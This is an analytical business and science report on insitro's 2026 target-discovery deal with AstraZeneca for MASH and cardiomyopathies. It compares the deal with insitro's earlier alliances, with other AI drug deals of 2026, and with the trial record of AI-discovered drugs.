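Surgeons rarely remove heart muscle from living patients, and adult heart cells survive poorly in the laboratory. Scientists therefore turn blood or skin cells into stem cells, and then into beating heart muscle cells. They can then use CRISPR to add or repair a variant, and compare two sets of cells that differ only in that gene.

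Li and colleagues used such cells to identify a new cause of dilated cardiomyopathy. They sequenced the protein-coding parts of genes in a family in which eight people had the disease, which pointed to damaging variants in a gene called C10orf71. Heart cells and small three-dimensional heart tissues grown from stem cells with such variants contracted poorly, although the cells' electrical activity was normal. Cells without the gene were also weak, but their sarcomeres looked normal. In mice that lacked the gene, omecamtiv mecarbil, a drug that activates myosin, restored contraction.

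Evidence from a family, human cells and mice makes a good case that defects in C10orf71 cause disease, but the gene isn't an easy target. The patients have too little of the working protein, so silencing the gene would worsen the disease, and the drug that helped the mice acts on myosin instead. Many other causes of dilated cardiomyopathy, including the common titin variants, also damage a protein that the heart needs. A company would have to restore the protein or find another gene that compensates for its loss, and experiments in cells could help find such a gene.

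The main limitation of heart muscle grown from stem cells is that its cells resemble those of a fetus more than those of an adult. They are small, their sarcomeres are poorly aligned, they beat on their own, and they rely more on sugar than on the fatty acids that fuel an adult heart. Cells grown for a few weeks in a dish may not reproduce a disease that appears at age 50. Researchers could miss a gene that matters only in mature cells, or choose a drug that corrects a weakness adults don't have.

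Scientists try to mature the cells by feeding them fatty acids, pacing them with electrical pulses and growing them in strips that pull against a load. These methods make the cells more like adult ones but don't reproduce the effects of decades of high blood pressure. *Engineered Heart Tissues* combined stem-cell heart muscle with fibroblasts, the cells that produce the heart's supporting tissue, then mapped which stretches of DNA were active in each kind of cell. Such maps are useful because most GWAS variants lie outside genes, in stretches of DNA that differ so much between species that mice are little help.

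Cells from a single donor also can't show why carriers of the same variant differ. The Jackson Laboratory's *JAX receives an up to $30M contract award* (2025) describes a project that will train AI models on data from mice and human stem-cell heart tissue with many genetic backgrounds. The project aims to predict which people a drug might harm, not to find targets, but similarly varied tissue could show which backgrounds protect cells from a cardiomyopathy variant.

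The liver makes transthyretin, so a search confined to heart muscle cells would have missed it. For heart diseases that begin outside the heart, insitro would have to rely more on human genetics and patient data.

insitro doesn't appear to have published any research on heart muscle disease. In December 2025, its company description on Business Wire still gave its focus as metabolic disease and neuroscience. This fits Koller's expectation that heart targets will take longer than liver ones.

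Insitro could apply its liver methods to the UK Biobank's heart scans fairly quickly, but academic groups have searched those scans since at least 2020 and published their findings. AstraZeneca's own trial data might be a better source of unpublished targets, since few research collections include as many people with a confirmed cardiomyopathy as the eplontersen trial did. Neither company has said whether the collaboration will use the trial data.

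## What earlier AI target-discovery alliances delivered

insitro has used a drug company's trial data before, in an alliance on MASH that began in 2019. It has since worked with Bristol Myers Squibb and Eli Lilly, and AstraZeneca has had AI partners of its own. Some of these alliances are old enough to compare the money promised with the money paid.

### Gilead and the first search for MASH targets

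Gilead, a California drugmaker, announced its deal with insitro in April 2019, when insitro was about a year old (Gilead, 2019). Gilead agreed to pay $15 million upfront and up to $35 million for early operational milestones. It could take up to five targets and would owe up to $200 million for each, spread over stages from laboratory work to sales. The deal was therefore worth at most $1.05 billion, of which 1.4% was paid upfront.

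Royalties from Gilead could reach the low double digits, compared with a single-digit rate from AstraZeneca. insitro also had an option to help develop one or more of the drugs, according to Xconomy's *Insitro Lands Three-Year Deal With Gilead to Find New NASH Drugs*. Reports of the AstraZeneca deal mention no such option.

The best description of the work is Koller's slide deck, *Machine Learning for Unraveling the Complex Biology of CNS Disease*, which draws on results insitro presented at a liver conference in April 2020. insitro trained a model on 4,178 biopsy slides from five Gilead trials to predict pathologists' scores. It then tested the model on 463 slides from different patients and hospitals, so the model couldn't do well just by recognizing how one laboratory stains its samples. The predicted and actual fibrosis scores had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the model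 ranked the slides in the same order as the pathologists. The correlations were about 0.7 for fat, ballooning and inflammation.

insitro wanted its model to score fibrosis on a finer scale than pathologists use. A pathologist who sees stage F3 in two biopsies taken a year apart records no change, but the model might score them 3.4 and then 2.7. Most patients don't change stage within a year, so a genetic search based on stages treats them all as identical. With the finer scores, insitro found two new variants whose association with fibrosis worsening or improving passed the usual GWAS threshold.

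These variants need confirmation in other patients. If each patient had two biopsies, the slides came from about 2,300 people. By the formula used for liver fat, a variant would have to explain about 1.25% of the variation to pass the threshold on average in a group of that size. That is about 40 times as much as the variant in the UK Biobank example explains. A few variants may be that strong, but in a small GWAS, chance has often exaggerated the effects of the variants that pass. Koller calls the biology "compelling" but doesn't name the genes or show results from a second group of patients.

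Even so, this is the closest insitro has come to searching for scarring genes in scar tissue, and such a search would suit AstraZeneca better than another one for liver-fat genes. AstraZeneca could supply biopsies from FORTUNA, its failed trial of AZD2693. With 220 patients, that trial is far too small for a GWAS of its own, but the finer scores could show whether the drug had an effect on fibrosis too slight to register in whole stages.

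insitro received its first operational milestone payment from Gilead in 2020, as insitro reported when it raised $400 million from investors the following March. It didn't disclose the amount. Neither company appears to have announced that Gilead selected a target, or how the alliance ended. insitro publicized the targets that Bristol Myers Squibb chose, so it would probably have publicized Gilead's too.

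In December 2019, two of Gilead's MASH drugs, cilofexor and firsocostat, failed to improve scarring in a Phase 2 trial. Gilead later tested them together with semaglutide but dropped the combination too, which left it with no drugs in development for fibrotic diseases, according to Fierce Biotech's *Gilead culls Novo-partnered MASH candidate and 2 cancer assets*. In October 2024 it also ended a MASH deal with the Korean company Yuhan that could have cost $785 million, BioWorld reported.

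Insitro first worked on MASH, the disease it is now studying for AstraZeneca, in a collaboration with Gilead that produced no publicly announced target. The dates don't fit very well with Gilead simply having lost interest in the disease. The deal was for three years, according to the title of BioWorld's *Gilead, Insitro ink 3-year collaboration in the NASH dash*, so it should have ended around April 2022 unless the companies extended it. Gilead had started the semaglutide combination trial only the year before and still had the Yuhan deal, so it was apparently willing to spend money on MASH when it would have been choosing targets from insitro. Perhaps insitro had none ready, Gilead didn't find them convincing, or Gilead's budget was already shrinking.

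### Three ALS targets for Bristol Myers Squibb

The alliance with Bristol Myers Squibb has gone better. It began in October 2020 as a five-year search for targets in two brain and nerve diseases, ALS and frontotemporal dementia. The initial terms were $50 million upfront, $20 million in near-term milestones and more than $2 billion in all, according to insitro.

The scientists made stem cells from patients' cells or by adding disease-causing mutations to other cells, then grew them into motor neurons, the nerve cells that die in ALS. They focused on TDP-43, a protein that normally sits in the nucleus and helps keep stray sequences, known as cryptic exons, out of messenger RNA. In nearly 97% of people with ALS, TDP-43 ends up in the wrong part of the cell, and the neurons produce faulty messenger RNA. insitro looked for genes that could limit the damage.

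Bristol Myers Squibb chose its first target, ALS-1, in December 2024, four years and two months after signing. It paid insitro $25 million for that choice and for earlier discovery milestones. In March 2026 it added two more targets, ALS-2 and ALS-3, for another $10 million. According to insitro, altering the targets in motor neurons restored the growth of the cells' long extensions and reduced the cryptic exons. The release gives no figures for either effect, and insitro hasn't named the genes, so outside scientists can't check the results.

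The $10 million works out to $5 million for each target chosen. If AstraZeneca pays a similar amount per target and chooses four, insitro would receive $20 million, or 1.4% of the $1.46 billion maximum, before anyone has designed a drug.

In the ALS announcement, insitro says Bristol Myers Squibb "nominated" ALS-2 and ALS-3, which insitro had identified. If the "AstraZeneca-nominated targets" that Wingrove mentions are chosen the same way, AstraZeneca will pick from insitro's suggestions.

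In October 2025, when the original contract was about to expire, Bristol Myers Squibb extended it for a year and agreed to pay up to $20 million for the extension, according to BioSpace's *BMS Deepens ALS Alliance With Insitro, Puts $2B+ On the Line*. The new work was to use ChemML, insitro's chemistry software, to design molecules against a target that insitro had already found. insitro (2025) again valued a successful drug at more than $2 billion. Adding this to the $2 billion from 2020 is probably a mistake, because both figures may include the same milestones.

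The extension matters more than the headline sum because Bristol Myers Squibb had seen five years of unpublished data and could have ended the collaboration at no cost. Instead, it decided to pay for more work and then chose two more targets. Scientists who knew the evidence judged it favorably, though that evidence came from cells in a dish.

For ALS-1, insitro is designing a small molecule for Bristol Myers Squibb and developing its own oligonucleotide, a short strand of RNA or DNA like the gene-silencing drugs for the liver. It has therefore kept a stake in a target it sold. It is unknown whether AstraZeneca allows a similar arrangement, but its exclusive rights to the selected programs make one less likely.

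ALS News Today's *Insitro, Bristol Myers extend research into new drug for ALS* reports that Philip Tagari, insitro's chief scientific officer, said the companies found their ALS targets "at record speed". That is hard to reconcile with the more than four years it took to select the first one. He may have been counting from when the cell models were finished, since building them would have taken a good part of the contract period. All three targets are for ALS. The companies have not yet announced any for frontotemporal dementia, the other disease in the 2020 deal.

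### What insitro gets from Lilly

In October 2024, insitro signed three agreements with Eli Lilly that reverse the usual roles. insitro had found the targets itself and kept worldwide rights to the drugs. Lilly supplies technology and expertise, and insitro pays Lilly any milestone payments and royalties.

Two of the agreements give insitro an option on Lilly's GalNAc technology for siRNA molecules aimed at two liver targets. CTRO-1013 is presumably one of these molecules. In the third, insitro and Lilly work together on an antibody for another metabolic target. Insitro says it will take over and pay for the remaining work after they choose a development candidate. So for these three programs, insitro has taken on the work that AstraZeneca will do in the new deal. Insitro would keep most of the profit, but it also has to find the money for trials.

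In September 2025 Lilly and insitro began a different project, to build models that predict how small molecules behave in the body. A molecule may bind its target well in a test tube and still be useless because the gut doesn't absorb it or the liver breaks it down within minutes. Chemists usually find this out by making the molecule and giving it to animals. insitro is training its models on decades of these results from Lilly, including some for molecules Lilly abandoned and never published.

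The models will be available to both companies and their partners, according to Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised insitro. AstraZeneca could therefore benefit from a competitor's data when insitro designs molecules for AstraZeneca, if their collaboration counts as a partnership under the Lilly contract. This would help most with heart drugs, since GalNAc can't carry a drug into heart muscle and a pill may be the most practical alternative. At least one large drugmaker, Lilly, has let insitro reuse a model trained on its data, but the AstraZeneca terms leave open whether insitro can do the same with AstraZeneca's data.

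### Investors' money and partners' money

About $150 million of insitro's roughly $800 million in capital is revenue from partners. A year or so ago, it was about $140 million of just over $750 million.

insitro seems to have raised almost all of the remaining $650 million by March 2021. Its first funding round brought in more than $100 million. According to Sacra's *insitro*, a profile of the company, it raised another $143 million in May 2020 and $400 million in March 2021. Those three rounds total at least $643 million.

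The announced payments total $100 million, about two thirds of the partner revenue, with $15 million from Gilead and $85 million from Bristol Myers Squibb. The other $50 million or so must come from payments whose size or timing the companies haven't disclosed, such as Gilead's operational milestones, the 2025 extension and whatever Lilly has paid. Most of the $100 million was paid upfront. Only $35 million was for results, out of more than $3 billion that the companies advertised across the Gilead and Bristol Myers Squibb deals.

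On 7 May 2025, insitro announced that it was cutting 22% of its staff, about 65 people, leaving about 230. It blamed economic uncertainty and said the cut would make its cash last into 2027, according to BioSpace's *Insitro Cuts 22% of Workforce, Extending Runway Into 2027*. The company also promised to be ready for human trials in 2026, but has since moved the first one to early 2027.

If each employee costs insitro $350,000 a year, including laboratory supplies and rent, a staff of 230 costs about $80 million a year. AstraZeneca's $40 million upfront payment would then cover about six months. The $10 million for the ALS targets and up to $20 million for the extension could bring that to a little over ten months. The real gain may be smaller, because insitro may already have counted on some partner payments in its 2027 forecast, and because the new collaboration brings new work.

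insitro will probably need more money from investors or partners before it can show whether CTRO-1013 works in patients. That gives it a reason to sign deals like this one even when they take staff away from its own drugs.

### AstraZeneca's work with BenevolentAI and Algen

AstraZeneca started its own alliance of this kind with BenevolentAI, a London company, in April 2019, the same month as the Gilead deal. BenevolentAI's software connected facts from scientific papers with genetic and other biological data, and ranked genes by how likely they were to influence a disease. The companies began with chronic kidney disease and idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause.

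AstraZeneca chose its first target, for kidney disease, in January 2021. By October 2022 it had chosen five. In the meantime the companies had extended the alliance to heart failure and lupus, an autoimmune disease, for another $15 million upfront, and AstraZeneca later picked targets for those diseases too. This alliance has produced more targets than any other in the group.

BenevolentAI struggled despite its alliance with AstraZeneca. The company went public in Amsterdam in April 2022. A year later its own lead drug, a skin treatment for eczema, failed to relieve itching and inflammation in a Phase 2a trial, and BenevolentAI announced that it would cut about half its staff. More cuts followed, and in March 2025 the company left the stock exchange and merged into a private company. By then, no drug aimed at a target from the AstraZeneca alliance was publicly known to have reached human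 trials.

A company can thus deliver what its partner asked for and still run out of money, because payments for targets are small and the large milestones are many years away. insitro is in a similar position, because a bad result for its own lead drug, CTRO-1013, could make it hard to raise money for anything else, including AstraZeneca's programs.

Such a collapse at insitro would disrupt AstraZeneca more. AstraZeneca took BenevolentAI's targets into its own portfolio once it had selected them, but under the new deal insitro keeps working on each target until there is a development candidate. If insitro failed before then, AstraZeneca might have to finish designing the molecule itself.

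In October 2025 AstraZeneca signed a deal worth up to $555 million with Algen Biotechnologies, a San Francisco company that uses CRISPR to turn genes up or down in cells and AI to interpret the results. The deal covers immune diseases, but the companies didn't name them or break down the sum, BioSpace reported. AstraZeneca gets exclusive rights to a defined set of targets from the partnership, according to Algen Biotechnologies (2025). The arrangement is much like the one with insitro and is still too new to judge.

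The table puts the alliances side by side. "Known payments" leaves out sums that the companies haven't disclosed.

| Alliance | Advertised maximum | Known payments | Targets selected | Drugs in human trials |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Gilead and insitro, 2019 | $1.05bn | $15m | None announced | None known |
| Bristol Myers Squibb and insitro, 2020 | Over $2bn | $85m | 3, all for ALS | None |
| Lilly and insitro, 2024 | Not disclosed; paid by insitro | – | 3, found by insitro | None |
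| AstraZeneca and BenevolentAI, 2019 | Not disclosed | $15m | 5 by October 2022, more later | None known by March 2025 |
| AstraZeneca and Algen, 2025 | $555m | – | None announced | None known |

### How long AstraZeneca may have to wait

BenevolentAI took 21 months to deliver a first target that AstraZeneca wanted, and insitro took 50 months to do the same for Bristol Myers Squibb. Counting from October 2026, AstraZeneca would get a target from insitro in July 2028 at BenevolentAI's pace, or in December 2030 at insitro's earlier pace.

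The methods explain part of the difference. BenevolentAI could start searching existing papers and databases on the first day, whereas insitro had to grow motor neurons and learn to measure what was wrong with them. The slower method has an advantage for AstraZeneca, which wants unpublished targets. Software that relies heavily on the literature is more likely to suggest genes that other companies can also find.

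Insitro has already done much of the slow work for the liver, so a first MASH target within two years seems realistic. For the heart, it has to choose a form of cardiomyopathy, grow the right cells and find a defect it can measure, much as it did for ALS, so a first target could plausibly take four years.

Turning a target into a drug takes several more years. insitro had two liver siRNA molecules by October 2024 and expects its first liver program to enter trials in early 2027. If CTRO-1013 was one of those molecules, moving it into a first trial will have taken more than two years, with a well-tested delivery method and a target that insitro chose itself. For ALS-1, the companies were still designing molecules in March 2026, 15 months after Bristol Myers Squibb selected it.

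The milestone estimate earlier in this report assumed a development candidate in year 3 and a first trial in year 4. On this evidence, those dates are optimistic for liver disease and very optimistic for heart disease. If every step came three years later, the discounted value of the milestones would fall from about $29 million to about $22 million.

### Why so few results don't settle the question

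On these timelines, an alliance signed in 2019 or 2020 would be doing well to have one drug in Phase 1 by now. It would be unreasonable to expect it to have shown that a drug helps patients. An alliance of this age would usually have no human trials to list, whether its method was good or useless.

The small number of targets is a problem, as well as time. Under the assumptions in the milestone estimate, a program has a 35% chance of reaching Phase 1, so three such programs would have a 27% chance (0.65³) of producing no trials, even with unlimited time. If all three ALS targets came to nothing, that alone would be weak evidence against insitro's platform.

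Showing that the platform works is harder still. Suppose insitro's targets double the Phase 2 success rate, from 30% to 60%. A nearly 80% chance of detecting that improvement would require Phase 2 results for about 15 drugs. Under the same assumptions, only 17.5% of programs reach Phase 2, so 15 results would require about 86 programs. Together, the alliances in the table have led to perhaps a dozen selected targets.

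Anyone who wants an answer sooner has to rely on weaker evidence, which is mixed. Bristol Myers Squibb renewed its contract after seeing the private data, which gives some reason for confidence. There is also some reason for doubt, because Gilead's contract, which concerned MASH, seems to have run its full term with no announced target. insitro had liver-fat estimates for about 263,000 fewer people then, and no IRS1 program, so it may do better now. If AstraZeneca hasn't selected a liver target by the end of 2029, it will be difficult to attribute the Gilead result to those earlier limits.

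## How the deal compares with other AI drug deals of 2026

It will take years to learn whether insitro's targets are any good, but AstraZeneca's terms can already be compared with what other drugmakers agreed to pay AI companies in 2026. The comparison requires care because "AI drug deal" covers at least four kinds of purchase: new targets, molecule design, existing drug candidates, and general AI software or computing.

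### What drugmakers are buying

AstraZeneca is mainly buying targets from insitro. The closest parallel is Boehringer Ingelheim's agreement with Envisagenics. It is worth up to $1 billion, according to The Biotech Times' *Envisagenics and Boehringer Ingelheim in $1bn RNA splicing deal* (2026). Envisagenics uses AI to look for tumor-specific targets that arise from RNA splicing, the process in which cells cut and rejoin RNA before making protein from it. Boehringer will aim several kinds of antibody-based cancer drugs at these targets. AstraZeneca's deal also includes some design work, because insitro has to find a molecule for each target.

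Other drugmakers are paying only for drug design. Genentech, part of the Swiss drugmaker Roche, has hired Earendil Labs to make bispecific antibodies for cancer. These bind two targets at once, for example to pull an immune cell onto a tumor cell. The companies agreed on the pairs of targets beforehand, so Earendil's task is to use its models to design antibodies that bind both targets, stay intact and are practical to manufacture.

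Zealand Pharma, a Danish obesity specialist, has a similar arrangement with Generate Biomedicines for proteins that act on several targets. The companies first define what a great medicine would do for patients, and Generate then designs molecules to match. In the same week of October, Vir Biotechnology agreed to use its own AI platform to design drug candidates for Gilead, 金融界 reports.

In its biggest AI-related deal of the year, AstraZeneca agreed in January to pay CSPC $1.2 billion upfront for eight obesity and diabetes programs (Barrie, 2026, *AstraZeneca signs $18.5bn weight loss drug deal with CSPC*). One of them, SYH2082, was nearly ready for Phase 1, and three more were at an earlier stage. The other four are new programs that will use CSPC's AI system for designing peptides, which are short proteins (BioSpace, *AstraZeneca’s China Trip Yields CSPC Obesity Deal Worth $1.2B Upfront*).

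| Date | AI company and buyer | Main purpose | Known upfront payment | Maximum | Upfront share |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2026 | CSPC and AstraZeneca | Existing obesity drugs, plus four new programs | $1.2bn | $18.5bn | 6.5% |
| January 2026 | Earendil and Sanofi | Molecule design for immune diseases | Up to $160m, with near-term payments | $2.56bn | Up to 6.3% |
| 2026 | Insilico and Lilly | Drug collaboration | $115m | $2.75bn | 4.2% |
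| September 2026 | Earendil and Genentech | Molecule design for cancer | $55m | $1.5bn | 3.7% |
| October 2026 | insitro and AstraZeneca | Targets and molecules for MASH and cardiomyopathies | $40m | $1.5bn | 2.7% |
| October 2026 | Generate and Zealand | Molecule design for obesity and metabolic disease | $30m | About $1.25bn | 2.4% |
| September 2026 | Envisagenics and Boehringer Ingelheim | Cancer targets | – | $1bn | – |
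| October 2026 | Vir and Gilead | Molecule design | – | $1.88bn | – |

Some of these figures are better sourced than others. Earendil Labs (2026) announced the $160 million from Sanofi, and *Earendil Labs Announces Strategic Collaboration With Sanofi* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised Earendil, confirms the total. For the Genentech deal, the headline of Taylor's *Roche's Genentech inks $1.5B bispecific pact with fast-rising Earendil* (2026) supports the maximum, but the $55 million comes from *Roche's Genentech Pays $55M Upfront for Earendil's AI-Designed Bispecifics* (2026), published by Nexithon Technologies, a less established outlet.

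The Insilico and Vir figures are less certain because they come from 金融界, which gave the wrong total for the insitro deal. 金融界 also calls the Lilly deal a collaboration without saying how much of the money is for new research and how much is for existing molecules.

Accounts of the Zealand deal differ slightly on milestone payments. pharmaphorum's *Zealand forges obesity alliance with AI specialist Generate* (2026) lists $35 million in early milestones and another $1.2 billion later, while The Biotech Times' *Zealand Pharma and Generate Biomedicines partner on AI protein drugs* (2026) puts total milestones at nearly $1.2 billion. The upfront share is 2.4% in both accounts.

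On this evidence, AstraZeneca's terms for insitro are ordinary. The upfront share falls between those in the Zealand and Genentech deals, and all three buyers are paying for drugs that don't exist yet. AstraZeneca's upfront payment to CSPC was 30 times as large as its upfront payment to insitro. That comparison gives a better idea of how much AstraZeneca is risking on insitro than the $1.46 billion figure does.

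### Why the totals aren't comparable

A milestone payment is worth more when the drug is closer to the market. Under the assumptions used earlier to value insitro's milestones, a program that starts without a development candidate has a 2.6% chance of approval. A drug about to enter Phase 1 has already cleared two of the steps, so its chance is 7.5%. A $100 million approval milestone would have an expected value of $2.6 million in the insitro deal, but $7.5 million for a drug like SYH2082. Discounting would widen the difference because the payment for SYH2082 would also come sooner.

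The deals also cover different numbers of programs. AstraZeneca's upfront payment to CSPC averages $150 million for each of eight programs, while Zealand's to Generate averages $15 million for each of two. insitro's average would be $10 million if the collaboration covers four targets. The CSPC average is misleading because the drug nearest to human trials probably accounts for much more of the price than a program that hasn't started.

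Sales milestones can make a deal's total look very large. CSPC can earn $3.5 billion for development and regulatory milestones, according to Barrie. That and the upfront payment make up $4.7 billion of the $18.5 billion total. The remaining $13.8 billion is presumably for sales, and CSPC would need several drugs with very high sales to collect it all.

Companies also define "upfront" differently. Sanofi's $160 million includes near-term payments that Earendil has to earn through early progress, so the amount paid on signing must be smaller. If Zealand and Generate had included near-term payments, their upfront figure would have been $65 million instead of $30 million, and the upfront share would have risen from 2.4% to about 5%.

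The totals leave out royalties, which may matter more than any milestone if a drug sells well. Sanofi will pay Earendil up to a low double-digit percentage of sales, Cooley reports, while insitro will get a single-digit percentage. On a drug with $1 billion in annual sales, a 12% royalty would bring in $120 million a year, while insitro would get at most $90 million. AstraZeneca's rights to CSPC's drugs exclude China, according to Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca returns to China's CSPC for $18.5B obesity deal*, whereas its rights to insitro's programs are worldwide.

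Agreements with AI and computing companies are even harder to compare, because the drugmaker is usually buying a service, and the seller normally gets paid for its use whether or not any drug works. Lilly and Nvidia are setting up a joint AI laboratory, Novo Nordisk has signed agreements with OpenAI and then Anthropic, and Merck has a deal worth up to $1 billion with Google Cloud for AI agents, 金融界 reports. AstraZeneca buys such tools too. It may pay the New York company Immunai up to $37.5 million over 2026 and 2027 for continued use of a platform that supports its cancer trials, according to Ynetnews' *Immunai expands AstraZeneca collaboration in deal worth up to $37.5 million*. That is almost as much as insitro's upfront payment, but it covers two years of work, while most of insitro's headline figure depends on events a decade or more away.

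Suppliers such as Anthropic could eventually compete with companies like insitro. 金融界 reports that Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

Roughly 175 AI-originated drugs have entered human trials and none has reached the market, according to an industry count cited by 金融界. Most are probably too new to have been approved. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) counted 75 that had entered trials by the end of 2023. If the two counts use similar definitions, more than half of the 175 have been in trials for less than three years. On the schedule used for insitro's milestones, a drug takes eight years to get from its first trial to approval, so only drugs that entered trials by about 2018 would be due for approval by now.

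Jayatunga and colleagues also found that 21 of the 24 drugs that had completed Phase 1 succeeded (88%), well above the usual industry rate. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about average, but with so few drugs the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

One would expect this pattern if AI had improved molecules but not targets, since Phase 2 is the first real test of a target. But there are other explanations. Many of the companies chose targets that earlier drugs had already shown to be fairly safe, which would raise the Phase 1 success rate whatever software they used. A small company with one main drug may also be more willing than a large one to move it into Phase 2 on modest evidence.

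Applying these rates to insitro would be generous, since most of the drugs came from companies with a different approach. Even so, they would raise the undiscounted value of insitro's milestones only from about $53 million to about $85 million, which is 5.8% of the maximum.

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the drug to watch. Insilico used AI both to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial in 71 patients. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 mL more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 mL less. The result is promising but not convincing, because only 18 patients took that dose and the trial was mainly meant to check safety.

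Insilico announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. The trial's lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well. Success in the trial would be the best evidence so far that AI can help find a target that matters in patients, although Insilico's methods differ from insitro's and one drug could succeed by luck.

### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

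The number of AI-discovered drugs depends on what AI must have done for a drug to count. Rentosertib qualifies on almost any definition. CTRO-1013 would qualify because machine learning helped insitro find the target, even if its chemists had designed the siRNA entirely by conventional methods. Generate used AI to engineer its lead drug, the antibody GB-0895, but other companies had already shown that blocking its target, TSLP, helps people with severe asthma. AstraZeneca and Amgen sell a drug that blocks TSLP.

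Under a broader definition that includes new uses for old drugs, AI has already contributed to an approved treatment. In early 2020, BenevolentAI's software helped its scientists identify baricitinib, Lilly's arthritis pill, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Lilly ran trials, and the FDA approved that use in 2022. Patients benefited, although AI had found neither a new target nor a new molecule.

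Personalized cancer vaccines are harder to classify. Moderna and Merck use an algorithm to choose which mutations in a patient's tumor the vaccine should teach the immune system to recognize. Their Phase 3 trial met both main endpoints, according to 金融界, which calls the result the first important validation of AI in target design. But the algorithm compares mutations within one patient, whereas insitro is looking for a gene that matters in many patients, so the vaccine's success is little evidence of whether insitro's approach works.

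Some counts classify the company rather than the drug. Jayatunga and colleagues looked at companies built around AI, which leaves out drugs that large drugmakers developed with similar software. Such counts will become less meaningful as nearly every drugmaker adopts these tools. The most useful number for judging the AstraZeneca deal would be how many drugs aimed at AI-chosen targets have succeeded in Phase 2 or later. That record is very short, much shorter than a count of 175 drugs suggests.

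### Koller's case for starting with the target

In August 2026 Koller published an essay called *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands* with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of insitro's investors. She divides drug development into finding a mechanism that drives a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and testing that drug in suitable patients. AI has advanced fastest at making drugs, according to a summary of the essay, DeepTech深科技's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告：AI制药不是魔法棒，下一代药物发现还缺1000倍数据* (2026). Koller expects AI to produce more and better molecules, but compares many of them to well-made keys for the wrong locks.

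She supports this with figures on the industry's drug programs. Between the mid-2010s and 2024, the number of active programs rose from about 11,000 to 21,000, while the number of new targets entering development each year fell from about 100 to 30. About a quarter of all programs now focus on just 38 targets, an average of nearly 140 programs per target. Better design software could worsen this crowding by lowering the cost of making another drug for a popular target.

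Better targets could prevent a large share of drug failures in trials, but probably less than half. Koller blames wrong targets for the fact that more than 90% of drugs that enter trials fail. *Why 90% of clinical drug development fails and how to improve it?* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2022) attributes 40% to 50% of failures to drugs that don't work well enough, about 30% to toxicity and most of the rest to poor drug properties or commercial decisions. Some of the drugs that didn't work also had reasonable targets. Eplontersen may have failed because too many patients already took another drug for the same problem, and AZD2693 may have failed because the trial included the wrong patients.

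Koller also argues that AI lacks the data it would need to find targets by reasoning alone. A language model can read every biomedical paper, but nobody has measured most disease mechanisms. The largest cell datasets cover hundreds of millions of cells, but they mostly record cells as they are. To choose a target, a company needs to know what happens after it switches a gene off. Koller estimates that a reasonably complete causal map would take about a thousand times as much data as exists today.

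A rough calculation shows why the number is so large. The pooled screen in the earlier example used 1,200 cells per gene. At that rate, testing all of the roughly 20,000 human genes would take 24 million cells, which is manageable. But genes interact, and testing all of the about 200 million possible pairs would take 240 billion cells for just one cell type under one set of conditions. No company will run all of those experiments, so models have to help choose which ones are worth doing. insitro feeds each round of results back into its models for this purpose.

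Koller also doubts that AI agents running automated laboratories will solve the problem quickly. Agents have improved fast at programming partly because a computer can check their code within seconds. The final check on a drug target is a clinical trial that takes years, and faster laboratory work helps only if it measures something that predicts how patients will do.

This warning is sound, and it applies to insitro too. Its liver experiments measured fat droplets in cells, and its genetic search used estimated liver fat, but the main danger to patients is scarring, or fibrosis. A faster search for genes that reduce fat could produce a long list of targets that do little for fibrosis. However, Koller told the Observer that insitro dropped one target that its AI had ranked highly, because the data behind it didn't establish that the gene caused the disease.

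Koller has a financial interest in this argument, since insitro's main advantage is the data it has spent eight years collecting. But Sharon Barr of AstraZeneca, which is paying insitro, agrees that choosing targets is among the hardest parts of research.

### The case for known targets

Investors have put far more money into companies that focus on drug design. Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company Alphabet created to design drugs with AI, raised $5 billion in November, more than six times what insitro has reported raising since its founding. Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, writes that Isomorphic has received the two largest investments in biotech this year.

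If an existing drug already helps patients by acting on a target, the largest uncertainty in Phase 2 is mostly gone, and a company can concentrate on making a drug that is safer, lasts longer or reaches more of the body. Iambic Therapeutics, which raised about $150 million on the stock market in October, is testing a pill against HER2, a target that doctors have treated in breast cancer since the 1990s. Iambic designed the pill to enter the brain, where these cancers often spread and which antibodies have trouble entering. The pill is in Phase 1, and Iambic hopes to start a trial that could support approval next year, pharmaphorum reports. insitro, founded about a year before Iambic, has not yet started its first human trial.

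Better molecules for old targets can also change how doctors treat a disease. Drugs that imitate GLP-1 had been on sale for more than a decade before semaglutide became a major obesity treatment and then a MASH medicine. Its developers succeeded by making a more effective, longer-lasting molecule for the same target.

The disadvantage is competition, because a drug that works can still earn little if patients already have something as good. Zealand has two obesity drugs in late-stage trials with large partners, both aimed at hormone receptors that other companies also target. According to pharmaphorum, neither has produced results suggesting it could displace the market leaders from Lilly and Novo Nordisk.

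Whether to pursue a new target or a known one depends on how much more a successful drug for the new target would be worth. If a known target doubles the chance of success in Phase 2, from 30% to 60%, a drug aimed at a new target has to be worth about twice as much when it succeeds, plus enough to cover the cost of finding the target. That could happen in dilated cardiomyopathy, where most patients have no drug that acts on the cause of their disease. It seems less likely in MASH, where a new drug will face more competition.

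AstraZeneca paid CSPC $1.2 billion for drugs that mostly act on familiar targets and insitro $40 million to look for new ones, so it can afford the loss if insitro's search fails.
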